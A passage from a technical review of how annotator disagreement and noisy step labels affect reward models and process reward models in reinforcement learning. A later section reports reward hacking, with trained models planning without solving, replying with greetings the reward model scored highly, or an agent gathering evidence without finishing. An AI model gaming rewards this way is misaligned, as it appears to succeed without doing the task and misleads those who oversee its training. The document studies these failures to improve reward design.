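Label errors also affect the data that researchers use to test a reward model, so even a perfect model would appear to make mistakes. If two annotators err independently at the same rate *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement *A* therefore determines *e*:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

In Wu and colleagues' study, workers judging relevance agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, which implies a labeling error rate of 9.4%. A perfect model would therefore match one worker's labels about 91% of the time. For factual errors, workers agreed 92% of the time, which implies a labeling error rate of 4.2%, so a perfect model would match one worker's labels about 96% of the time.

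Other explanations of the same agreement rate give lower ceilings. Suppose the workers always agreed on 66% of sub-sentences and tossed a coin on the other 34%. They would still agree 83% of the time, but no model could match one worker's labels on more than 83% of sub-sentences (the 66% plus half of the 34%). If the workers are interchangeable, every other pattern of disagreement falls between these two cases. The ceiling is therefore between 83% and 91% for relevance, and between 92% and 96% for facts.

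The actual reward models reached 69.6% and 77.8%, at least 13 points below the lower ceilings. Noise in the test labels accounts for only a little of this gap. If the models' mistakes are independent of the workers', inverting the flipping formula gives the models a true accuracy of about 74% and 80%. A model that labeled every sentence factually correct would score about 68%, assuming the test data had the same share of errors as the training data.

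Noise in the training labels probably explains some more of the relevance model's mistakes, because the researchers had only about 2,800 annotated answers and used a small language model. However, random noise alone would not produce such a clear pattern. Each of 20 sub-sentences on which the model contradicted the human label involved background information, and the model rarely misclassified a direct answer. The model received only the question and the answer being evaluated, so it could not check background against a reference answer the way the workers did.

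The factual model often failed on sentences that paraphrased the source passages instead of copying from them. Over 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers, and the model detected more than 80% of those. Its failures were therefore concentrated in text that is hard for a small model to check, and cleaner labels alone would not fix them.

Low accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy of the alternatives. The same researchers trained a reward model on workers' choices between whole answers, and it predicted those choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

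### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by flipping labels on purpose. Most such experiments use comparisons of whole responses, where a flip swaps the preferred response with the rejected one.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% were flipped. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily. Theory predicts this pattern, because the gap in these models is the logarithm of the odds that one response is better. With 10% of labels flipped, the gap cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, however obvious the choice. With 30% flipped, the limit is 0.85.

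Accuracy stayed stable while individual judgements changed. At 10% noise, the preference flip rate was already 11%, which suggests that the model's preference reversed on about one pair in nine. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped and the labels held no information. This tendency to score longer responses higher is separate from the penalty on length that comes from multiplying step scores.

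*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found several preference datasets fairly robust to flipped labels. But a reward model with fairly good accuracy can still fail when used to pick one response out of many. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped, and used each to choose the best of a growing number of candidates. With 25% or 35% flipped, choosing from more candidates eventually gave worse responses. The highest-scoring of many candidates is often one that the reward model has overrated.

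The closest experiment to dense rewards is in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). The researchers trained models to learn a reward for every step of simulated tasks from one label per attempt, and swapped up to half of the labels between attempts. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of labels had to be wrong before the strongest model did as badly as the simplest one did with clean labels. Performance declined at different rates across tasks. A program produced these labels, and each covered a whole attempt, so the result does not show how well a process reward model would tolerate errors in human step labels.

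Uniform flipping is also the mildest kind of noise, as the calculations above show. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a more realistic kind. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and they were more likely to be flipped when the two were similar in strength. The paper's training methods were robust to these flips. That is encouraging for preferences, because confusing two of nearly equal strength does little harm. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning steps, since an error that is hard to notice can ruin a solution as thoroughly as an obvious one.

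### How Monte Carlo labels go wrong

Automatic step labels have different errors from human ones. A Monte Carlo label depends on whether a language model can finish the solution correctly from a given step. The label can be positive for a wrong step if the model later corrects the mistake, or negative for a correct step if the model makes a mistake of its own later.

A common rule labels a step correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. If each continuation succeeds with probability *r*, a step with *N* continuations is labeled correct with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. When *r* is 0.1, this probability is 57% for eight continuations and 81% for sixteen. Extra sampling therefore makes a false positive more likely when the step is wrong but the model occasionally recovers from it. When the step is right but the problem is hard enough that *r* is 0.1, eight continuations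 still label it wrong 43% of the time.

Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Accuracy was between 61% and 67% for seven sampling models, and a general model with 32 billion parameters (63%) did no better than a mathematical one with 1.5 billion (67%). The human labels contain errors too, but even if 10% of them were wrong at random, the true accuracy of the best Monte Carlo labels would still be only about 71%.

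*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Monte Carlo labels locate the first error in ProcessBench solutions, using eight continuations per step. The labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the continuations, and for 51.8% with a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Human annotators did much better. A single annotator matched the final label on roughly 84% to 89% of the same solutions, based on the vote counts that Zheng and colleagues published. This comparison somewhat overstates human accuracy, because each annotator's vote helped decide the final label and the researchers had discarded the most disputed solutions.

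The Monte Carlo errors were also systematic. Marks that came too early were concentrated on questions the sampling model could rarely solve. With the stronger Qwen model, marks that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it kept recovering from mistakes until too many had accumulated. Drawing more samples from the same model would therefore mostly repeat its errors, while a different model would make different ones.

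These errors carry over into the PRM. Xie and colleagues show a solution in which a model factorises 10101 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the same PRM gave a correct conversion from base 3 only 40.3.

Human and Monte Carlo labels are both weak on solutions that reach the right answer. People overlook subtle mistakes in these solutions, and Monte Carlo labelling tends to mark their steps as correct. Ding and colleagues say their method cannot correct this Monte Carlo error.

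### Comparing the sources of labels

ProcessBench is the most common test of whether a PRM can locate errors. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the exact first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts one with no errors. The table combines results from Ding et al. and Xie et al. for PRMs with about 7 billion parameters, all from the same Qwen family.

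| Training labels | Training samples | Olympiad-level solutions (OlympiadBench): errors located | Olympiad-level solutions: sound ones accepted | Average F1, all four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd dataset) | 445,000 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 12.6% | 60.1% | 30.4 |
| Monte Carlo, with noise-aware training | 128,000 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |
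| Monte Carlo, denoised (SCAN) | 197,000 | 44.2% | 47.8% | 59.1 |
| Monte Carlo and a model judge | 1,500,000 | 55.7% | 85.5% | 73.5 |

Models trained on human labels clearly outperformed those trained on either set of unprocessed Monte Carlo labels, although the Math-Shepherd dataset is much larger. The model trained on Math-Shepherd accepted nearly everything on hard problems, as the formula for missed errors predicts when many wrong steps are labeled positive.

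The two improved Monte Carlo methods have a slightly higher average than the human labels. The SCAN model does better than the model trained on human labels on grade-school and ordinary competition problems, but worse on OlympiadBench, where its F1 is 45.9 against 50.7. It also rejects more than half of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 13% for the human-label model. A dense reward with so many false alarms would often penalise correct reasoning.

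Much of the accuracy of the best model in the table comes from its judge, a much larger language model that checked the solutions for errors. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from 2024, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to find the first error.

Combining human step labels with final-answer labels also helps. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and on other solutions labelled only by whether they reached the right answer. The model estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the chance that it repairs a broken one, so a label on the final answer can influence the scores of earlier steps. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 using the human step labels alone and 56.2 using final answers alone. This is still well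 below the 73.5 of the judge-assisted model from 2025.

Differences between label sources almost disappear when a PRM only has to choose among finished solutions. Ding and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to problems from four datasets. The average accuracy was 69.3% with human labels, 68.3% with the Math-Shepherd labels and 70.1% with either SCAN or a model judge. Taking the most common answer without a PRM gave 68.7%.

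The study by Gadetsky and colleagues is better controlled, because it compares training with and without human labels on the same PRM800K solutions. The researchers inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability a language model assigned to each sequence of signs. They then trained a PRM to predict the first-error positions that scored as most plausible across a batch of solutions. When used to choose the best of eight solutions, this PRM reached 60.1%, and an otherwise identical PRM trained on the human labels reached 60.0%.

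Human step labels still have value. The PRM trained without labels averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, below the 56.5 of the smaller model trained on human labels, although the two started from different language models. ProcessBench is a more relevant test of labels for dense rewards than choosing between finished solutions, because a dense reward needs the error in the right place. Choosing between solutions requires only a rough idea of which is sound, and a PRM can often do that while misidentifying the step that contains the error.

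### Training on noisy step labels

Most methods for coping with noisy step labels target the particular errors of Monte Carlo labelling. SCAN starts by having a model answer each question 64 or 128 times. The share of right answers, which Ding and colleagues call self-confidence, indicates how far to trust the model's labels on that question. The procedure then has four parts:

1. Keep only questions on which self-confidence is high.
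2. Use solutions with right answers as fully correct examples, and run Monte Carlo labelling only on those with wrong answers.
3. Divide each step's success rate by the model's self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. If the model solves a question half of the time, a step from which half of the continuations succeed shows no sign of an error and gets a full score.
4. Use these graded scores only for the two steps before the apparent error, where the true error often lies, and label earlier steps simply as correct.

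The share of solutions with a wrong first-error label fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. The researchers measured this on ProcessBench because their own training data had no human labels to compare with. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out difficult questions, and leaving them out may also explain the many false alarms on Olympiad-level problems.

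The two-step tolerance is a compromise. The PRM quickly learned the misplaced labels when no graded scores were used, and it learned the sampling model's weaknesses when they were used everywhere. Ding and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data because further passes led to rapid overfitting, though they note that overfitting was slower with human labels.

Li, Huang and colleagues also found that graded Monte Carlo labels did worse than yes-or-no labels, with an F1 of 61.5 compared with 65.1 on a visual reasoning test with human step labels. This is consistent with the earlier finding that soft targets help with human votes, because a vote share reflects how many people consider a step correct, whereas a Monte Carlo score also reflects how difficult the rest of the problem is.

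Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. First, a language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it explicitly revised the step. If so, the continuation no longer counts as evidence that the step was correct. With one sampling model, this raises the accuracy of the labels from 61% to 68%. Next, they train a PRM and compare its scores with the labels. Wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, the PRM's score replaces the label, and training starts again. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

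The first stage raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the second raised it to 57.4. Choosing the best of eight solutions improved less, from 71.5% to 75.9%, and taking the most common answer gave 75.8%.

Replacing labels that conflict with the model's predictions could also be used on human data, but it is riskier there. It works when errors are scattered, because the model has learned the right pattern from the other labels. It cannot remove a misconception that annotators share, because the model has learned it too and its predictions match the wrong labels. It may even remove good labels. If most annotators overlook a subtle kind of error, the correct labels from the one annotator who marks it will conflict with the model's predictions.

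Consensus filtering instead keeps only the solutions on which Monte Carlo labels and a model judge agree. This method produced the 73.5 in the table. Ding and colleagues tried it with 100,000 samples and QwQ-32B as the judge. After filtering, F1 was 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with their denoised ones, so the quality of the original labels still mattered. Like discarding solutions on which people disagree, the filter has the drawback of favoring easy cases, where agreement is more likely.

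Another approach is to select solutions whose labels are both informative and trustworthy. Li, Huang and colleagues worked with 565,000 labelled solutions to visual problems, in which only 3.6% of steps had a negative label. They score each solution by

$$\big(p_{+}(1-p_{+}) + 0.05\big)\,R$$

where *p*₊ is the share of steps with a positive label and *R* is the average success rate of continuations from those steps. A solution with four positive steps out of six and an *R* of 0.6 scores 0.16. One with only positive steps and an *R* of 0.95 scores 0.05, because it contains no contrast between right and wrong.

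Training on the top 10% of solutions by this score gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random 10% and 65.1 for the full dataset. A second language model needed the top 25% to match its result on the full dataset. Choosing a quarter of the solutions only for reliable positive labels gave an F1 of 62.8, lower than the 63.4 from a random quarter. The most reliable labels tend to be on solutions without errors, and a PRM cannot learn to recognise errors from those.

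## What unreliable labels do to the trained model

A mistaken reward usually affects more than one token, because reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that come after it. How much a labelling error matters depends on how far its effects spread and whether the model can learn to exploit it.

### How a misplaced mark changes the return

The return of a token is the sum of the rewards from that token onward:

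$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, makes distant rewards count for less unless it equals 1. The algorithm compares each return with a baseline, which is roughly the expected return. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

Suppose that token 9 of a 20-token answer is wrong and should get a penalty of −1, and that all other rewards are 0. With undiscounted returns, errors in placing the penalty have these effects:

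| Penalty | Tokens with a return of −1 | Tokens with the wrong return |
|---|---|---|
| At token 9, as it should be | 1–9 | None |
| Five tokens late, at token 14 | 1–14 | 10–14 |
| Five tokens early, at token 4 | 1–4 | 5–9 |
| Missing | None | 1–9 |

If a penalty comes five tokens late, the wrong token's return still includes all of it, but so do the returns of the next five tokens, which did not cause the error. If the penalty is missing, the returns of the wrong token and every token before it are missing it too. The difference is larger when the error comes later in the text. For an error at token 90, a five-token shift still changes five returns, while an omission changes 90. Boundary noise should therefore do less harm than omission, unless the error is in the first few tokens or the mark comes too early and leaves the wrong token unpenalised.

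Discounting narrows the gap between shifting a penalty and omitting it. If γ is 0.9, moving the penalty from token 9 to token 14 reduces its effect on tokens 1 to 9 by 41%, but also penalises tokens 10 to 14. The changes in return total 6.6 for the shift and 6.1 for the omission, compared with 5 and 9 without discounting. If γ is 0, each token's return is just its own reward, so the shift changes two returns and the omission changes one. But at 0.9, 59% of the penalty still reaches the wrong token after the shift, while none does after the omission.

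Many algorithms also train a value model, *V*, to predict future reward from each point in the text. Wu and colleagues calculate the advantage as

$$A_t = \sum_{i \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{i-t}\big(r_i + \gamma V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i)\big)$$

The expression in brackets measures how much better or worse things turned out at token *i* than the value model predicted. The setting λ controls how much of that difference counts toward earlier tokens.

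A good value model can correct for late marks. Suppose λ = 0, γ = 1, the penalty for a wrong token is −1, and the trained model gets token 9 wrong 30% of the time, so *V* is −0.3 just before it. With the penalty in the right place, the wrong token has an advantage of −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. If the penalty always arrives five tokens late, the value model learns to predict it as soon as the wrong token appears. *V* then drops from −0.3 to −1 at token 9, so the wrong token's advantage is still −0.7, and token 14, where the penalty arrives, has an advantage of 0.

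The value model can't correct omissions in this way. If annotators miss 30% of these errors, *V* is −0.21 before the wrong token and −0.7 after it, so the advantage shrinks to −0.49. A mark placed too early is worse, because the penalty comes before the model writes the wrong token.

In practice, value models are imperfect. Wu and colleagues got their best results with a λ of 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for preference rewards. If the value model had learned nothing and γ were 1, a λ of 0.95 would act as a discount, and a five-token delay would weaken the penalty on earlier tokens by 23%.

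The same researchers also tested an extreme form of omission by removing one reward model at a time, as if annotators had missed every error of that type. The factual reward model classified 73.5% of sentences as error-free before reinforcement learning, 82.5% after training with all three rewards, and 64.0% after training without the factual reward. Without the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 tokens to 179 because the model copied a lot of text from the source passages. In both cases, the remaining rewards pushed the model towards errors that no reward penalised. A closer test of the calculation above would train one model on a copy of a dataset with shifted marks and another on a copy with some marks deleted.

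### Why consistent mistakes grow during training

Random errors in a reward push the model in different directions on different samples, so they largely cancel out. A consistent error pushes the model in the same direction every time, which makes certain outputs more common. The algorithm then samples and reinforces those outputs more often.

The penalty for drifting from the original model only slightly limits this growth. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(*R*/β), where *R* is the output's total reward. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions skip a difficult step in a way annotators overlook, and the reward model scores these solutions 0.5 higher than the rest. Their share rises from 1% to 60% if β is 0.1, and to more than 99% if β is 0.05. Before training, this scoring error raised the average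 reward by only 0.005, so a test on ordinary outputs would hardly have detected it.

Misconceptions shared by annotators are more dangerous than scattered errors. But when data are scarce, scattered errors can also lead the reward model to make consistent mistakes. If a phrase occurs in only three training examples and two of them have the wrong label, the model may favour that phrase wherever it appears.

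### Models that exploited step rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more reward without doing the task better. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed it with a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed at its 25th step. In one solution, the first three steps only planned the work, and several of the six steps that carried it out were wrong. The planning steps had high scores, so training made them more likely and the faulty attempts less likely. The model learned to plan without solving anything. By the 80th training step, its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

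The researchers then replaced the sum with a minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0, so adding more good steps does not increase the return. The best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% from training on checked final answers. But at training step 270, the rewards rose while correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the PRM scored these replies highly.

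Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from one test of 40 problems. On the other four tests, the average was 46.0%, compared with about 45.3% for either reward alone.

Only some of this behaviour could come from unreliable labels. A planning step contains nothing false, and the descriptions of PRM800K's neutral label do not make clear whether it covers such steps, so annotators could reasonably have approved many of them. The greetings have a different cause. Cheng and colleagues point out that the PRM scores each step without information about whether another will follow, so perfect agreement between annotators would not have prevented the greetings.

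*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* justifies step rewards with a theorem that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem applies to rewards that measure the change in a score from one step to the next, provided all finished answers end at the same score. Adding up a PRM's raw step scores can change the best policy, because every acceptable step increases the total.

Rewards based on changes in a score also limit the damage from a single wrong score. In an experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. If the score after sentence 3 is 0.2 too high, sentence 3 gets 0.2 too little reward and sentence 4 gets 0.2 too much. These errors cancel in the undiscounted returns for the first three sentences, so only sentence 4's return is wrong.

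Gadetsky and colleagues used the minimum method to compare two PRMs trained on the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. The two were equally good at choosing between finished solutions. As rewards, they behaved very differently:

| Model in training | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 iterations | Finished with no sign of hacking |
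| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | Finished with no sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked | Hacked |

This doesn't prove that errors in the human labels caused the collapses, because the researchers also trained the PRMs differently. Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the same human dataset, and it lasted about 270 steps with the 7-billion-parameter mathematical model, while Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM lasted fewer than 50. The labels alone cannot explain that difference. Gadetsky and colleagues leave open where the extra robustness comes from.

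More accurate PRMs can be exploited too. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the PRM trained on judge-assisted labels, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the product of that PRM's step scores reached 14.2% accuracy on a standard mathematics test, compared with 39.8% after training on checked answers. Its outputs scored 0.51 on the PRM used in training and 0.03 on a different one. A 7-billion-parameter model was hardly affected.

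To address this, Agrawal and colleagues use step rewards only on problems where every sampled solution has a wrong answer, since answer checking then gives the model nothing to learn from. They credit each step with the sum of the step scores from there to the end, which they argue smooths out noise in individual scores. The smaller model reached 41.6% accuracy with these sums and 38.4% with each score alone. Cheng and colleagues' sums led to collapse, but Agrawal and colleagues compare the sums across solutions to the same problem and give answer checks priority. Without that priority, accuracy fell to 34.0%.

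A similar failure occurred outside mathematics. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned rewards for useful intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, close to the 0.559 it scored when trained on outcome rewards alone.

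General guides disagree about whether PRMs or outcome reward models are easier to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates PRMs as harder to hack, while Zheng and colleagues' survey of PRMs rates outcome models as the most resistant because they rely on verified answers. The experiments support the survey's rating for tasks where a program can check the answer. They provide less evidence about tasks without such a check, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of PRMs much less than those of outcome models.

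In these experiments, accuracy gains for a Qwen2.5-Math model are weak evidence that its rewards were accurate. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, although Llama and OLMo models do not. The collapses are stronger evidence about reward quality, because they show the model learning to exploit specific flaws.

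### Training results despite low agreement

Low agreement on exact spans has not prevented researchers from training better models. Wu and colleagues asked workers to compare answers from a model trained on fine-grained rewards with answers from one trained on ordinary preferences. Workers preferred the fine-grained model's answer on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%), preferred the other model's answer on 49 (24.5%), and rated the rest as ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

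The evidence on specific faults is clearer. The fine-grained model's answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, a difference that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. They also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text. However, the same group of workers supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any misconception they shared would have counted in the model's favour.

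This comparison changed both the number of rewards and what they measured. The experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of density better, because both versions used the same automatic toxicity score. Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while a single reward at the end reduced it only to 0.130. Dense rewards can help considerably, but this experiment used no human span labels.

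CH-Wang and colleagues improved a model using marks that rarely matched exactly between annotators. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each disliked passage in turn, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Based on human judges' choices, the trained model had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preference pairs. In Elo, a scale for pairwise contests, that 169-point gap means an expected win rate of about 73%. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, spread over seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 4 to 247 points.

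The result shows that marks can be useful without matching. It doesn't show that they could train a reliable dense reward, because CH-Wang and colleagues trained no reward model. Their method avoids most of the harm that disagreement could do:

- The rewriting model could edit beyond a mark's boundaries, so a badly placed boundary did little damage.
- An omission created no false label.
- Each annotator's marks guided a separate rewrite, so nobody had to merge conflicting marks.

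Marking precise locations may also have contributed little. Training only on the original and the fully edited version gave a rating of 1612, and the difference from 1634 was not statistically significant. A useful control would have the model revise its answers with marks in random places or with no marks, since rewriting alone may explain part of the improvement.

Because people disagreed about where failures occur, Chang and colleagues rewarded each set of instructions as a whole. The share of instructions without a critical failure rose by 10 to 13 percentage points for three models, and the gains held when other AI judges did the scoring. The rewards came from an AI judge trained on another model's verdicts, so human disagreement affected the choice of reward but not the training labels. The researchers report no run with a step-level reward, so the gains show that location labels were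 unnecessary here but don't show that using them would have failed.

Models also exploited rewards given for the whole output. Without a separate reward for suitable length, the models wrote instructions 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the references, and their scores rose misleadingly.

### Earlier comparisons of step and answer labels

The first systematic comparison, by Uesato and colleagues, found that step labels improve a model's reasoning more than its final answers. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The rate of reasoning errors behind right answers varied more. It was 3.8% for the model trained with a PRM, while the lowest rate among models trained from a few examples directly on final-answer correctness was 12.4%.

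Training with an outcome reward model instead reduced the rate to 5.5%, or to 3.4% for a model that had also been trained to imitate human solutions. The outcome model's scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, so on these simple problems it had apparently learned much of what step labels would have taught it.

The raters disagreed too often for the smaller differences to mean much. The largest difference, 12.4% against 3.8%, remains whether both raters must find an error (2.1% against 0.5%) or one is enough (22.8% against 7.1%).

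Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had different training sets, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, in which step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

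In that comparison, a large PRM supplied the step labels using one standard, so the result concerns the value of detailed labels rather than the effects of human disagreement. Lightman and colleagues also never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either reward, so their results don't show whether it would have learned to exploit either one.

### Noise or information

Most projects that collect step or error labels treat disagreement between annotators as noise, and remove annotators or labels that seem unreliable. CH-Wang and colleagues instead treat disagreement as information about the preferences a model should accommodate.

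The case for removing disagreement is strongest when a label has a correct value that doesn't depend on the reader, as with arithmetic, logical validity, dates and claims that a source document can settle. If one annotator accepts 12 + 5 = 18 and another rejects it, their disagreement isn't evidence about what users want, and keeping both labels weakens the penalty for a real error. This is a reason to find the correct label rather than delete whatever the majority rejects, because many annotators can make the same mistake, and training can amplify it.

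Disagreement between labels is most worth keeping when it concerns tone, length or level of detail. A reader who wants a brief answer and one who wants background can both be right about what suits them. Forcing them to agree would make the labels more consistent but less representative, because it would discard one reader's preference. The trained model would then serve that reader badly every time.

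A trained model can lose the disagreement among readers even when the labels preserve it. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer an informal tone and 40% a formal one, and that the reward equals the share of readers who would be pleased. Informal answers then get a reward of 0.6 and formal ones 0.4. If the original model used both tones equally and β is 0.05, the ideal trained model is informal 98% of the time, so the 40% get the tone they prefer almost as rarely as they would under a majority vote. CH-Wang and colleagues' result doesn't show whether this happens in practice, because they trained one model on everyone's edits and pooled the judges' choices when rating it.

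Serving both groups requires rewards that can vary with the reader. One way is to change the weight on relevance, as Wu and colleagues did. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 tokens to 110 and raised the share of sentences that the factual reward model classified as error-free from 76% to 86%. A developer could offer both versions instead of using a single reward that imposes the same compromise on everyone.

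Asking annotators to relabel the same items a few weeks later helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. If people change their own labels, much of the disagreement is probably carelessness or guessing. If they repeat them, their standards are stable, but a stable label can still reflect a mistake rather than a preference, as when someone who believes that 481 is prime approves the same false step every time.

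Some disagreements are neither mistakes nor differences in preference. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a true but unproved step counts as wrong, which clearer instructions can settle. Other disagreements arise because one label combines several kinds of judgement. Wu and colleagues' irrelevance category also covers repetition. An annotator can check for repetition in the text, but whether background information is relevant depends on what the reader already knows. Separate labels would let researchers correct mistakes about repetition without erasing differences in how much background people want.
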